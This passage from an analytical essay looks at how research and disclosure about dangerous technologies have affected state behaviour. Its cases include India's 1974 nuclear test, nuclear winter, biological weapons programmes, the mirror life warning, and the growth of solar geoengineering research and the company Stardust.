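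Miller calls the old fear that nuclear energy programmes lead to weapons a partly "self-defeating prophecy", because governments that feared the link created rules that weakened it. The restraint therefore comes from those rules, and a research programme without them might have a different effect. A government can also avoid scrutiny by having no energy programme. In 1983 the CIA found no identifiable weapons programme in Iraq and thought a bomb would depend critically on another country supplying a reactor. Iraq pursued enrichment instead, largely without other countries' knowledge.

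All these estimates are unstable because the events are rare. When Miller dropped Iran from one simple model, a result close to statistical significance became clearly insignificant. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* explains that states hide their weapons programmes, so researchers disagree about which countries had one and when, and small changes in these judgements can change the findings. For example, Kroenig lists Egypt as receiving French help with reprocessing from 1980, but also cites it as a country that failed to find a nuclear supplier.

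Bell (2016), in *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation*, tested the variables from earlier statistical studies. Only a minority strongly explained which states had sought or acquired the bomb, and even fewer helped predict it. Solingen and Malnight (2023), in *More Noise Than Signal in Proliferation Studies*, largely agree and note that the literature offers more explanations than there are cases. They also object that most models assume a factor has the same effect in every period. That assumption is a serious flaw in models of nuclear cooperation, because the rules changed greatly after 1974.

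The studies give fairly good evidence that direct help with weapons materials lets states that want a bomb build one sooner. The evidence that research makes states want a bomb is much weaker.

### India's 1974 test

In 1956 Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor near Bombay, later known as CIRUS, and the United States supplied its heavy water. India promised to use the reactor for peaceful purposes, but the agreement did not require international inspections. CIRUS started up in 1960. Indian engineers then built a reprocessing plant, using a chemical process that the United States had declassified, and extracted plutonium from the used fuel.

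India's motive for a bomb came mainly from China rather than from nuclear research. India had lost a border war with China in 1962, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. Days later Homi Bhabha, who led India's atomic energy programme, said on national radio that atomic bombs were cheap. He quoted prices that American researchers had published for peaceful nuclear explosives, but those prices left out the cost of the reactors and plants needed to make the nuclear material. Bhabha had an interest in a larger programme and was using open foreign research to argue for it, much as critics of solar geoengineering research fear scientists in that field will do.

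On 18 May 1974, India exploded a device under the Rajasthan desert using plutonium from the CIRUS reactor. It called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion" and denied breaking its promise to Canada. The claim was more plausible then than it sounds now, because both superpowers were studying nuclear explosions for mining and digging canals. But a bomb and a peaceful nuclear explosive work in the same way, so a promise of peaceful use gave Canada little protection. Canadian prime minister Pierre Trudeau had warned in 1971 that such a test would make Canada reconsider its nuclear cooperation. Canada suspended its help within days of the test and ended it in 1976.

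CIRUS gave Indian leaders the option to build a bomb years earlier than they would otherwise have had it, but it did not give them a reason to want one. India did not test again until 1998, so the option did not lead straight to a large arsenal. The case fits Fuhrmann's argument best. Kroenig does not count a research reactor as sensitive assistance and does not list India as a recipient. Miller counts India's power reactors but not CIRUS. Two of the three main studies therefore leave out the reactor in the best-known example of peaceful assistance leading to a bomb.

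After the test, the main exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which published common rules in 1978. That year the United States began requiring buyers of its nuclear exports to allow inspections at all their nuclear facilities, including those built without American help. The group adopted the same condition in 1992. During the 1970s the United States also blocked or restricted proposed exports of enrichment and reprocessing technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan.

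The United States imposed sanctions on India in the late 1970s but waived them when other strategic aims took priority. In July 2005 President George W. Bush agreed to allow civilian nuclear sales to India, which still had not signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Fuhrmann attributes the deal to an American wish to counterbalance China. A state considering solar geoengineering could reasonably expect other governments to forgive it eventually if they needed its help.

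### Whether latent capability brings security

Latent capability is the knowledge and equipment that would let a state build a weapon quickly. One common scale counts seven ingredients, including uranium deposits, nuclear engineers, explosives specialists and nitric acid production.

*The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* argues that a latent nuclear capability can give an unarmed state some influence. The state can threaten to build a bomb if provoked, threaten to build one during a war and retaliate later, or leave an enemy unsure whether it already has one. The chapter finds this path to security "rife with obstacles" and sets out conditions under which it might work. If a state can gain security without finishing a weapon, it could have less reason to finish one.

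A rival may attack a state before it finishes building a bomb. A cross-national study summarised by the Rising Powers Initiative, a research programme at George Washington University, found that the risk of attack rises as a state gets closer to the bomb, especially in disputes over territory. Once the state has a bomb, the risk falls sharply, though not below the level for states that never sought one. A state close to having a bomb therefore has a reason to finish quickly. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* covers more than ten military strikes on nuclear programmes, and many of the targets were officially peaceful and under IAEA inspection. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, although American intelligence agencies had reported in March that Iran was not building a weapon.

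Japan has had an advanced nuclear programme for decades but has not built a bomb. Miller attributes this to the American alliance, public opposition and international norms, and also to the nuclear industry, which relies on imported uranium. After North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, Japanese industry officials opposed even discussing a weapon because of the risk to their plans for reprocessing fuel. An established programme can therefore create a lobby against unilateral action if the industry involved depends on foreign suppliers. A solar geoengineering programme that relied on other countries' engines, airbases and data might create a similar lobby.

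This kind of restraint can weaken when alliances weaken. Dalton (2026) reports that officials, politicians and analysts in Washington, Seoul, Tokyo and Warsaw are again discussing whether more American allies should have nuclear weapons. Years of peaceful conduct show a state's intentions so far, but a government with different intentions could still use the state's latent capability to build weapons.

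### Flyorov and the missing papers

In 1939 physicists worldwide were publishing work on nuclear fission, the splitting of uranium atoms that makes a bomb possible. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in the United States, urged his colleagues to stop because German scientists might use the results. A French team refused and published an important measurement, but by mid-1940 American journals had begun to hold papers back.

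In 1940 Georgy Flyorov and a colleague discovered that uranium sometimes splits without any outside trigger. Early in 1942, while serving with the Soviet air force, Flyorov visited a university library in Voronezh to see how foreign scientists had responded. He found no response, and he noticed that the leading Western physicists had stopped publishing on fission altogether. He concluded that they were secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

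Flyorov was right, but it is hard to show that his letter changed Stalin's mind. Soviet spies had sent details of the British bomb project to Moscow in the autumn of 1941, so the government already had better evidence than a gap in the journals. Stalin approved a small programme in September 1942, but gave it overriding priority only after the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945 had shown that the weapon worked. The bombing probably did far more to speed up the Soviet programme than the gap in the journals had.

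Secrecy may have been more useful against Germany. Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that very pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists tested impure graphite, got a worse result and relied on scarce heavy water from Norway, a supply the Allies could attack. Historians dispute how much this mattered, since the German project also lacked money and political support.

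Withholding one measurement denied a rival a technical detail without attracting attention, but when a whole field stopped publishing, an expert could infer that governments had taken it over. Experts could draw the same inference about solar geoengineering if a country's scientists published freely on particles and aircraft for years and then stopped. Withholding dangerous details from the start, under published rules, would be less alarming than suddenly ceasing to publish.

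### Nuclear winter

In December 1983 five American scientists, including the astronomer Carl Sagan, published *Nuclear Winter* in the journal *Science*. They calculated that smoke from burning cities could block enough sunlight to bring severe cold to much of the Northern Hemisphere, even in summer. Sagan argued in *Foreign Affairs* that a large first strike might therefore destroy the country that launched it, even if the other side never fired back. He put the threshold for severe cooling at roughly 500 to 2,000 warheads, at a time when the world had more than 50,000.

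These findings ought to restrain even a selfish government, because they concern harm to the attacker. Soviet leaders did not have to rely on American scientists alone for them. Vladimir Aleksandrov and Georgiy Stenchikov in Moscow also predicted severe cooling, using a climate model adapted from an American one.

In a 2000 interview, Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, said the knowledge that nuclear war would cause a nuclear winter had been "a great stimulus to us" to act. This is direct testimony from one of the two people best placed to limit the arms race. There is no comparable testimony in the other cases of research into harm. But Gorbachev was speaking about fifteen years after the events and explaining a policy for which people admired him. He also had other reasons to want arms control, including a weak economy and, from 1986, the Chernobyl disaster.

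Government actions at the time suggest the research had a smaller effect. The Soviet stockpile continued to grow until about 1986. In 1985 the US Defense Department told Congress that the nuclear winter findings strengthened the case for newer weapons and missile defences, which it already wanted. In 1987 the two governments agreed to scrap a class of missiles that carried only a small share of their warheads, and in 1991, as the Cold War was ending, they signed a treaty on deep cuts to long-range weapons. The United States and Russia each still have several thousand warheads, more than Sagan's threshold.

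Scientists also disputed how severe a nuclear winter would be. In 1986, three years after the original prediction, Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a more detailed climate model and predicted much milder cooling, which some people called "nuclear autumn". A government that disliked the original conclusion could now cite credible research to question it. Later models again found severe and longer-lasting effects, but scientists still disagree about how much smoke would reach the stratosphere.

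Both superpowers already had a strong reason not to strike first, since the other could retaliate with thousands of warheads. After the Cold War, retired Soviet officers and analysts told American interviewers that the high command had believed it must avoid nuclear war under all circumstances. Under the simple decision rule, the expected penalty for striking first was already far larger than any benefit, so another large harm could hardly change the result. Findings about drought could matter more to a state considering solar geoengineering, because the expected benefits and harms might be much closer in size.

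Findings about a large nuclear strike also don't give states a reason to avoid smaller ones. In 2007 climate scientists calculated that a war between India and Pakistan using 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs could cool the planet and damage harvests far from the fighting. Each country then had about 60 warheads, and by 2025 each had about 170 or more. Neither government seems to have treated the research as a reason to stop building warheads. Much of the predicted harm would fall on other countries, and each government was more worried about the other.

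## Biological weapons programmes and the research of rivals

Parson warned that a government that suspects a rival's research may start a programme of its own. Biological weapons are a good test of this, because a laboratory that studies disease looks much the same whatever its purpose. Governments have had to guess what their rivals' biologists were doing, and they have often guessed wrong. Historians can now check many of those guesses because Britain and the United States have opened most of the relevant papers. However, Japan destroyed many of its own, and Russia keeps the important ones closed.

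### Ishii and the 1925 ban

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war but did not stop states from acquiring or stockpiling them (Zanders, *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, 2025). *The Geneva Protocol at 90, Part 1* (Arms Control Law, 2015) reports that the negotiators came to understand that they could not legally restrict any other activity connected with the weapons without first banning their use globally.

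Pacific Atrocities Education's *Imperial Japan's Chemical Warfare Development Program* reports that Shiro Ishii, a Japanese army doctor, believed a weapon the whole world was willing to outlaw could help Japan expand in the Far East. He was lobbying for a weapons programme by 1927, and in 1928 he left for a two-year tour of the West. He later led Unit 731, which killed prisoners in experiments and took part in germ attacks on Chinese cities.

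Historians have ample evidence of the programme and Ishii's lobbying for it, but they know of his inference from the ban mainly through later accounts. He was also an unreliable witness. The encyclopedia article *Shirō Ishii* says he probably exaggerated his travels to mislead investigators. He had other arguments, including that bacteria would cost less than conventional arms, and his superiors already wanted to expand in China. The ban may have helped him promote an idea he already favoured.

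If the story is true, the ban was an attention hazard, since it alerted an ambitious officer to a weapon he might have overlooked. But dozens of governments knew about the treaty, and few of them started programmes. Japan signed the protocol in 1925 but did not ratify it until 1970, so its officers could see from the treaty that other countries feared the weapon, and Japan was not bound to give it up.

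### Mistaken beliefs about Germany

German agents had infected Allied livestock during the First World War, so fear of German germ warfare had some basis. France began research in the early 1920s, with officials citing German intentions. The work slowed later in the decade, when relations with Germany improved, and revived in the mid-1930s as they worsened.

In 1934, an article by the journalist Wickham Steed raised the alarm in Britain. Steed claimed to have papers from the German General Staff describing secret tests with harmless organisms in the London Underground and the Paris Metro. Nobody has established that the papers were genuine, but the story persisted. An American official history from 1944, quoted in a University of Oxford catalogue entry, called the article "highly sensational" but still recounted its claims.

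Brian Balmer's *Britain and Biological Warfare*, which draws on declassified documents, begins its account of British policy with the fear of sabotage on the Underground. A government committee started studying the danger in 1936, and its early advice was mainly about protecting public health. According to a review of the book, Britain's network of public health laboratories grew out of this concern. By 1940 Britain also had a secret military research group, which later developed weapons for retaliation.

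In October 1941 Henry Stimson, the American secretary of war, asked scientists to investigate biological warfare. The official reason, also clear from the American papers, was that potential enemies might use it. The United States had a large programme by 1943. When Allied investigators reached Germany in 1945, they found that it had made no substantial offensive effort and that Hitler had forbidden one.

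These cases support the claim that states start programmes because they believe rivals have them. British and American officials gave that reason in private, where they had less need to justify themselves. But private arguments can still be self-serving, and a scientist who wanted a laboratory had a strong reason to mention Germany. *The Role of Scientific Discovery* (Davison, 2005) examines the advances in biology that made organised programmes possible. Without those advances, fear of Germany could not have produced a usable weapon.

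Germany is a counterexample, because it believed its rivals had biological weapons programmes but did not build a comparable one. Its agents were reporting on British research by 1941, and its troops had found evidence of the French programme when they occupied Paris. These discoveries encouraged some German research, mostly defensive, but Hitler kept his ban on offensive work.

The Allies also paid less attention to Japan, which had the largest programme. Chinese officials reported Japanese germ attacks during the war, but Western governments were slow to believe them. After the war, American officials gave Ishii and his colleagues immunity from prosecution in exchange for their data, partly to keep it from the Soviet Union. The United States had learned it was wrong about Germany, but it kept its programme and justified it by pointing to a new rival. Correcting a mistaken belief may therefore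 do little to stop a programme once it has staff, buildings and a purpose that officials can transfer to another enemy.

### American renunciation and Soviet expansion

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons and limited American work to defence. He extended the decision to toxins three months later. Declassified papers from the policy review show that officials doubted the weapons' military value, particularly for a country with nuclear weapons. Outside scientists, notably the biologist Matthew Meselson, also argued that poorer states could learn from American research how to obtain a cheap weapon of mass destruction. Protests over chemical weapons and the Vietnam War gave Nixon a political reason too, though how much they influenced him is less clear.

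The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological agents in types and quantities with "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The Soviet Union signed it and then greatly expanded its own secret programme, partly through an ostensibly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people.

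The account of Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, is a serious problem for the claim that openness reduces suspicion. The United States had announced that it was giving up biological weapons, destroyed its stockpile and converted some of its laboratories to civilian work. Yet Alibek said that he and his colleagues believed the American programme had continued in secret.

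American intelligence may have encouraged that belief. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat and historian, argued that the United States had used double agents to feed Moscow false information about a continuing secret programme. If so, the United States was undermining its own truthful public claim that the programme had ended. In 1975 a Senate committee found that the CIA had kept a small stock of toxins despite Nixon's order. The discovery came too late to cause the Soviet expansion, but it would have confirmed the view of a suspicious Soviet officer.

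Alibek's testimony shows what insiders said to one another, but it doesn't explain why the leadership approved the expansion. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who wrote the fullest history of the programme, describe other pressures. Soviet biology had fallen badly behind, and leading scientists saw military money as a way to catch up in genetics. The programme dated from the 1920s, so Nixon's decision cannot explain why it began. Without the leadership's records, nobody can tell whether Soviet leaders feared an American programme, saw a chance to get ahead or mainly listened to their scientists.

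In December 1991 Alibek, a well-informed expert, joined a Soviet delegation to four American sites. He later wrote that the visits changed his mind and convinced him the United States had no offensive programme, but that officials in Moscow still wanted a report saying it had one. Their institution, whose budget depended on the threat, did not change its position.

### Why the convention has no inspectors

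A defensive biological programme has to study the weapons it defends against. Its scientists handle dangerous organisms in secure buildings, test protective equipment and try to anticipate an enemy's plans. An offensive programme needs much of the same expertise and many of the same facilities. The two differ mainly in intentions and scale, and outsiders can see little of either. Nuclear inspectors can account for scarce materials, but microbes multiply, so a small stock does not prove that a programme is harmless.

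This difficulty helps to explain why the 1972 convention has no inspection system. The Soviet Union had long opposed inspections on its territory. American officials thought nobody could verify a ban reliably, and they had already decided to give up the weapons whatever other states did. A member that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, but any of the five permanent members can veto the Council's response. After a deadly outbreak near a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979, Moscow blamed contaminated meat. The dispute continued until 1992, when President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the military had caused the outbreak.

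Inspections can work if inspectors have enough power. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors in Iraq traced unexplained imports until the government admitted in 1995 that it had run an offensive biological weapons programme. But Iraq had destroyed weapons in 1991 without inspectors present and could not later prove it. In 2003, American and British leaders still wrongly believed that Iraq had biological weapons.

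In 1986 members of the convention agreed to exchange annual declarations about relevant laboratories and outbreaks, but many have never filed them regularly. Negotiators later drafted a protocol that would have added compulsory declarations and visits. The United States rejected it in July 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose commercial and defence secrets.

### Secret biodefence projects

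Six weeks after that decision, *The New York Times* revealed that the United States had been running several secret biodefence projects. The CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb. A Pentagon agency had assembled a small production plant from commercial equipment to see whether a terrorist group or another state could do so unnoticed. Officials also planned to reproduce a modified organism that Russian scientists had described.

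US officials said that the projects were defensive and that the convention allowed them. Critics replied that the convention's exception for protective work covers only organisms, and that a separate clause bans weapons and equipment designed to deliver them for hostile purposes. They added that the United States had not included the projects in its annual declarations, and that it would have protested if Iran had done the same.

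The public record supports the defensive motive, since there were real Soviet weapons to understand and no evidence has emerged that the United States intended to use what it built. The projects gave other governments a precedent for similar secret work, and their disclosure just after the protocol's rejection made the American position look self-serving. But no released document shows that a state began an offensive programme in response, so the claim that the projects weakened the convention is an inference.

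Disclosure has not ended suspicion either. The United States openly supported public health laboratories in Ukraine, and in 2022 Russia cited that support as evidence of a weapons programme. Russia took the first formal complaint under the convention to the Security Council, where only China voted with it. Russia may not have believed its own accusation, and a government looking for a pretext can use disclosed laboratories as easily as secret ones.

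### The mirror life warning

The scientists who warned about mirror life had to decide whether publicising the danger might help to create it. Many biological molecules come in left- and right-handed forms, and all known organisms use the same form of each. Mirror life would use the opposite forms. Immune systems might fail to recognise a mirror bacterium, so it could infect people, animals and plants and spread widely. No mirror organism exists, but *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) estimates that scientists might be able to make one in ten to thirty years.

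Researchers were at first attracted to the idea of making mirror bacteria. In February 2019 about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met to suggest ambitious projects for the US National Science Foundation and favoured this one, according to Stephen Ornes's article *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*. The same year, Ornes reports, the funder Open Philanthropy began paying for biosecurity research that included the risks of mirror life. In December 2024, 38 scientists in nine countries published a warning about mirror life in *Science*, with a 300-page technical report, as JCVI, an American genomics institute, announced.

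The *Technical report on mirror bacteria feasibility and risks* explains why it was published. Making mirror bacteria within a decade would take an effort comparable to the Human Genome Project, with many skilled scientists, a large budget and specialised supplies, so a reckless group could hardly do it alone. The greater danger was that well-meaning scientists and funders would do the work without realising where it led. A warning would stop them while telling a malicious group very little it could use soon. The report also says that a sustained effort could keep the technical barrier high. Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* summarises its authors' view that silence would probably have led to the organism's creation in the ordinary course of research.

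This reasoning is stronger for mirror bacteria than for the weapons Ishii wanted. Mirror bacteria might spread everywhere, including the country that made them, so even a selfish government has reason to leave them alone. John Glass, one of the scientists behind the warning, told Scientific American in *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that none of them had thought of a countermeasure good enough to save the biosphere. That should deter a state that wants a usable weapon, but it would not deter a group that wanted a catastrophe.

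Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, doubts that mirror bacteria would be dangerous. He told Scientific American that they would compete poorly and probably not survive well, and he questioned the value of raising an alarm so far ahead of any threat. If he is right, the warning has needlessly discouraged useful work. Research on mirror molecules could lead to new medicines without producing a living organism. In a *Nature* commentary, Ting Zhu, a leading researcher on such molecules in China, discussed whether to stop that research. *Mirror Life* (2025) lists the commentary among the contributions to the debate.

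Noema quotes George Church, a geneticist at Harvard, as saying that somebody "sufficiently mischievous" could already start from the published work. This counts against the authors' confidence in the barrier, though it is partly an argument for warning people before they publish more. Further study could also bring the danger closer, even though policymakers need more evidence about it, according to a Centre for Long-Term Resilience report summarised in Longterm Wiki's *Gap consolidation of the mirror life evidence base*.

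The case for disclosure is weakest against a major power. An effort on the scale of the Human Genome Project is beyond a terrorist group, but the Soviet Union hid a programme of tens of thousands of people for almost two decades. A government like that would not need the help of scientists abroad. The expected harm to itself would restrain it, but it might discount that harm if it thought it could develop a private defence. Research on countermeasures could therefore make mirror life more tempting. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, advise American policymakers to treat countermeasures as "constrained contingencies" and to begin work on legislation and treaties at the same time, because both take a long time.

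### Responses through 2026

The Congressional Research Service (2025) briefed the US Congress on the warning within weeks, and scientists held meetings at the Institut Pasteur, the University of Manchester and elsewhere. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that the scientists who issued the warning do not believe anyone is now trying to make mirror bacteria, although they could not know about a secret project. Some of them had worked towards making the bacteria and stopped, which is the clearest sign that publicity restrained somebody.

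Agreement that mirror life is dangerous has not produced agreement on what to prohibit. Glass said in 2025 that "pretty much everyone" thinks creating it is a very bad idea, according to *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026). *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025) reports less certainty in a survey of people who would conduct or oversee such research. In the survey, 36% said they did not know how risky the research would be, and 34% called it very or extremely risky. Only 27% supported prohibiting research aimed at making mirror organisms at this stage, while 31% opposed it and 42% were unsure. But 80% thought governments should already be considering how to govern the field.

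The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments by scientists and funders, which could prepare the way for stronger government action. It now convenes an international group to develop policy, whose four co-chairs include the president of a Chinese Academy of Sciences institute in Shenzhen, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group*. The US National Academies held a workshop whose proceedings, *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), distinguish mirror molecules from self-sufficient mirror cells. The two efforts are not fully independent, because the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund requested the workshop and supplies the Carnegie group's secretariat. The people who wrote the warning organise meetings through the same fund.

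The firmest government action came in July 2026, when the United States Government (2026) barred federal funding for the creation of mirror organisms as part of a wider policy on dangerous biological research. The policy also encourages other countries to stop such work. It does not ban privately funded projects, a step that would require legislation, and it exempts most purely computational research. As of September 2026, no government had prohibited mirror life research by law, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026).

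Scientists have mostly criticised the policy's other provisions. The American Society for Microbiology said the policy's broad categories would make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Huxiu quotes the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter controls, as saying the policy could be too loose or too strict in practice.

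The policy may also do less to reassure rivals than a simple funding ban would. It prohibits federal support for life sciences research in "countries of concern", and Huxiu reports that this excludes researchers in China. It allows faster review of some potentially dangerous projects that officials consider critical to national security, and annual public reports on the reviews will omit sensitive information. Each rule has a reasonable purpose, but together they reduce contact between American and Chinese biologists and allow work that Beijing cannot see.

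### When openness reassures and when it advertises

Openness reassures a rival when it includes evidence that a cheating state could not easily fake. Nixon's announcement offered no such evidence, because a government with a secret programme could have made the same speech. Site visits provided better evidence, but they persuaded individuals more readily than ministries with programmes to protect. Visits and staff exchanges would probably help most before a rival has built such a ministry. Exchanges show colleagues how a laboratory's staff spend their time as well as what they publish.

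Publicity is more likely to make a technology attractive when it suggests that the user would gain and others would suffer. Ishii reportedly saw the 1925 ban that way. "Confronting risks of mirror life" described a danger to everyone and was published while the organism was still out of reach. A warning that named only foreign victims, or that came when a state could act within months, would be much riskier. Findings about solar geoengineering carry more of this risk than the mirror life warning did, because the harms of spraying would be less evenly shared.

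## What has happened as solar geoengineering research has grown

Solar geoengineering research has grown greatly since 2009, which allows a rough test of the two arguments. If research makes states more likely to use the technology, the governments that funded the research should have moved closer to deployment by now. If research restrains states, those governments should have lost interest or accepted limits as the results came in.

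No state has been reported to have deployed solar geoengineering. On 19 November 2026 ARIA, the British agency that paid for the crisis simulations, still described a decision to deploy as a future event. On 3 December *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement* (Kushnir et al., 2026) also assumed that deployment was still a future decision. Private releases have been tiny. Make Sunsets, an American start-up, launches weather balloons carrying sulfur dioxide and sells "cooling credits". In December *What happened to Make Sunsets?* (Kloosterman, 2026) reported that the company had 13 months of cash left.

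The absence of deployment is weak evidence for either side. Suppose that research raised the chance that some state would deploy in a given year from 0.1% to 1%. The chance of 17 years without any deployment would then be 84% instead of 98%, so there would probably have been no deployment either way. No state could have run a large programme in this period anyway, because the aircraft for one do not exist. Useful evidence has to come from earlier signs, such as money, lobbying, equipment and rules.

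### Britain's two rounds of research

In 2009 the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, published a report on geoengineering and recommended that Britain spend £100 million on research. A parliamentary committee held an inquiry, and the government paid for three projects. One of them, SPICE, planned to pump water up a one-kilometre hose to a tethered balloon, to test equipment that might one day carry particles to the stratosphere. The scientists called off the test in 2012, partly because of a dispute over a patent application. The projects ended in 2014, and the government did not renew them.

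Bodansky and Parker, writing in Issues in Science and Technology in 2021, cited the lapse of British research as evidence against a slippery slope from research to use. Few governments knew more about the technology, and Bodansky and Parker thought a Conservative government might have been expected to prefer an engineering solution over regulation. They also noted that British emissions had fallen by over 30% since the report, though that concerns moral hazard rather than unilateral action.

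Britain then started funding research again. ARIA is now providing £56.8 million for 22 projects on "climate cooling", according to SRM360's *What's New in Solar Geoengineering Funding?*, and in 2025 another public funder, the Natural Environment Research Council, launched a five-year modelling project worth £10.5 million. Together that is about two-thirds of what the Royal Society had asked for 16 years earlier, before allowing for inflation. ARIA has not allocated all of its money, and some of its projects study other ideas, such as thickening sea ice. It says it wants to learn whether any of these methods could be feasible, scalable, safe and governable. It also funds a few small outdoor experiments on questions that researchers cannot answer with models.

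Bodansky and Parker's inference was therefore premature, since a seven-year pause did not show that Britain had lost interest permanently. But the pause still counts against lock-in, because the scientists and institutions of the first round could not keep their funding. The dates better fit a slower process, in which the Royal Society report may have made the subject respectable enough for a public agency to take up later. Rising temperatures could also have led to the same decision without the report, and the British record does not show which explanation is right.

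Britain is also a poor test of whether research leads states to act alone. Horton and colleagues list no British company among the leading airframe makers, and ARIA is not trying to build a fleet. Research has, if anything, led Britain to do more research.

### Experiments that opponents stopped

Harvard's balloon experiment, SCoPEx, is the best-known case of opponents halting research. Bodansky and Parker counted it as the sixth outdoor experiment on solar geoengineering and said that nobody thought it posed an environmental risk. It had an independent advisory committee, but the researchers had not consulted the Saami, the Indigenous people of northern Sweden, before preparing to fly there. The flight was postponed in 2021, and in 2024 Harvard announced that the project would not go ahead. Also in 2024, the city of Alameda, California, stopped a University of Washington test of cloud brightening,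 which uses sea-salt spray to make clouds more reflective.

These cases suggest that research is more likely to be stopped than to lead to deployment. Universities depend on their reputations, and even a small, harmless experiment can be too much trouble for them. But after Harvard's experiment was stopped, David Keith, who had led its research programme, went on to direct the University of Chicago's initiative, CSEi. SRM360 reports that CSEi has $14.6 million lined up for three years and the university president's support to host ten permanent faculty, which would make it one of the largest academic groups in the field.

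Opponents can also stop only the experiments they know about. A 2023 presentation to investors in Stardust Solutions, a company that hopes to sell the technology to governments, stated that the company had already conducted outdoor experiments at low altitude, according to SRM360's *Stardust*. The public had not known about them. Stardust says it was only checking measuring equipment, using commercially available materials such as the white smoke from air shows. If that is true, the work was trivial, but Harvard had to abandon a comparably harmless experiment after announcing it. As with Project West Ford, the organisation that disclosed its plans was the one that faced protests.

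### The growth in funding

SRM360's *Who Funds Work on Solar Geoengineering?* (2026) counts $267 million of funding through 2025. Of this, $214 million came in 2021–25, 11 times as much as in 2011–15, or more than 8 times as much after inflation. Without Stardust, funding would still have risen about sevenfold before inflation.

| Source of funding | Through 2025 | Committed from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
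| Charities and foundations | $102 million | $101 million |
| Governments | $87.5 million | About $53 million |
| – United Kingdom | About $15 million | $49.3 million |
| – United States | About $26 million | $0.4 million |
| Companies and their investors | $77.5 million | None known |

The British and American figures through 2025 are each government's overall total minus its commitments. Britain's lead is recent, since the United States had still spent more by the end of 2025.

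EnviroNews Nigeria's *Research reveals increase in solar geoengineering funding in last five years* (2026) reports a separate count that found a similar rise in funding, from just under $6 million in 2020 to more than $60 million by September 2025. The trend is more reliable than any single total. For example, Clark's figure of just over $100 million for 2008–2021 is about twice what SRM360's numbers imply for the years up to 2020. SRM360 also has ties to the field it measures, since its board includes the head of one funded group, Reflective, and a senior member of another, the Degrees Initiative.

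Judged by spending, the world is nowhere near deploying solar geoengineering. Research spending averaged about $44 million a year in 2021–25, less than half of 1% of the tens of billions of dollars that a large programme would cost annually.

How the money is spent is a better sign of lock-in than the total. About half has gone to research, mostly at universities, and 21% to non-profit groups that work on awareness and advocacy. Some newer groups exist to speed up research. Reflective says it wants to "radically accelerate" work on stratospheric aerosol injection, and its funding rose from $1.8 million in 2024 to $7.6 million in 2026. The Arctic Stabilization Initiative, which studies a different way of cooling the Arctic, wants to raise $60 million for research that would include field experiments. Organisations like these have a reason to argue for the next stage, as Andow's sources predicted,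 though none of them needs a state to act alone.

The field has also become more open about its ambitions. In October 2026, more than 250 people from six continents met in Reykjavik for a three-day summit on intervening in the climate. Heatmap's *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) describes the gathering as still deeply divided over money, governance and deployment. Heatmap links the change of mood to the United Nations' acknowledgement that limiting warming to 1.5°C is out of reach. The climate has been getting worse throughout the period, which would have increased interest in the technology even without the earlier research.

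### Stardust Solutions

Three Israeli physicists founded Stardust in March 2023. *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles* (Jamie Young, 2026) reports that two of them, Yanai Yedvab and Amyad Spector, had been nuclear physicists for the Israeli government, though the company says it is not affiliated with that government. By March 2026, Stardust had raised $75 million, more than any government or charity has spent on or committed to solar geoengineering. The first $15 million came from Awz Ventures, an investment firm with ties to defence agencies.

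Stardust's work is close to pure capability research. It is developing reflective particles to replace sulfur, along with systems to disperse and monitor them. It wants government contracts and has hired a Washington lobbying firm. *A closely guarded plan to cool Earth is revealed* (Hiar, 2026) reports that the company's 2023 presentation to investors proposed "global full-scale deployment" as soon as 2035, with revenue of about $1.5 billion a year. Stardust says the presentation no longer reflects its thinking.

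For its first three years the company worked largely in secret, and scientists had to sign nondisclosure agreements before they could study its technology. In May 2026 it disclosed that the particles are specks of silica half a micron wide, and it posted six papers online. It had planned to test the particles in flight in April 2026, according to the newsletter review *Solar Geoengineering in 2025*. Aircraft would have drawn stratospheric air inside for the experiment and released nothing. According to later reporting, the company has no current plans for outdoor tests.

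The papers are best read as work by a company with a product to sell. *Solid-particle stratospheric aerosol injection* (2026) uses a simplified model to compare particles and ways of injecting them. Its first three authors work for Stardust, and another advises the company. One referee, the climate scientist Ben Kravitz, recommended rejection because the paper gave no evidence for its claim that the particles would not react with other chemicals in the stratosphere, and because it ignored years of earlier work. He also admitted to a low opinion of the company. An anonymous referee rated the paper's scientific merit as high and asked for minor revisions.

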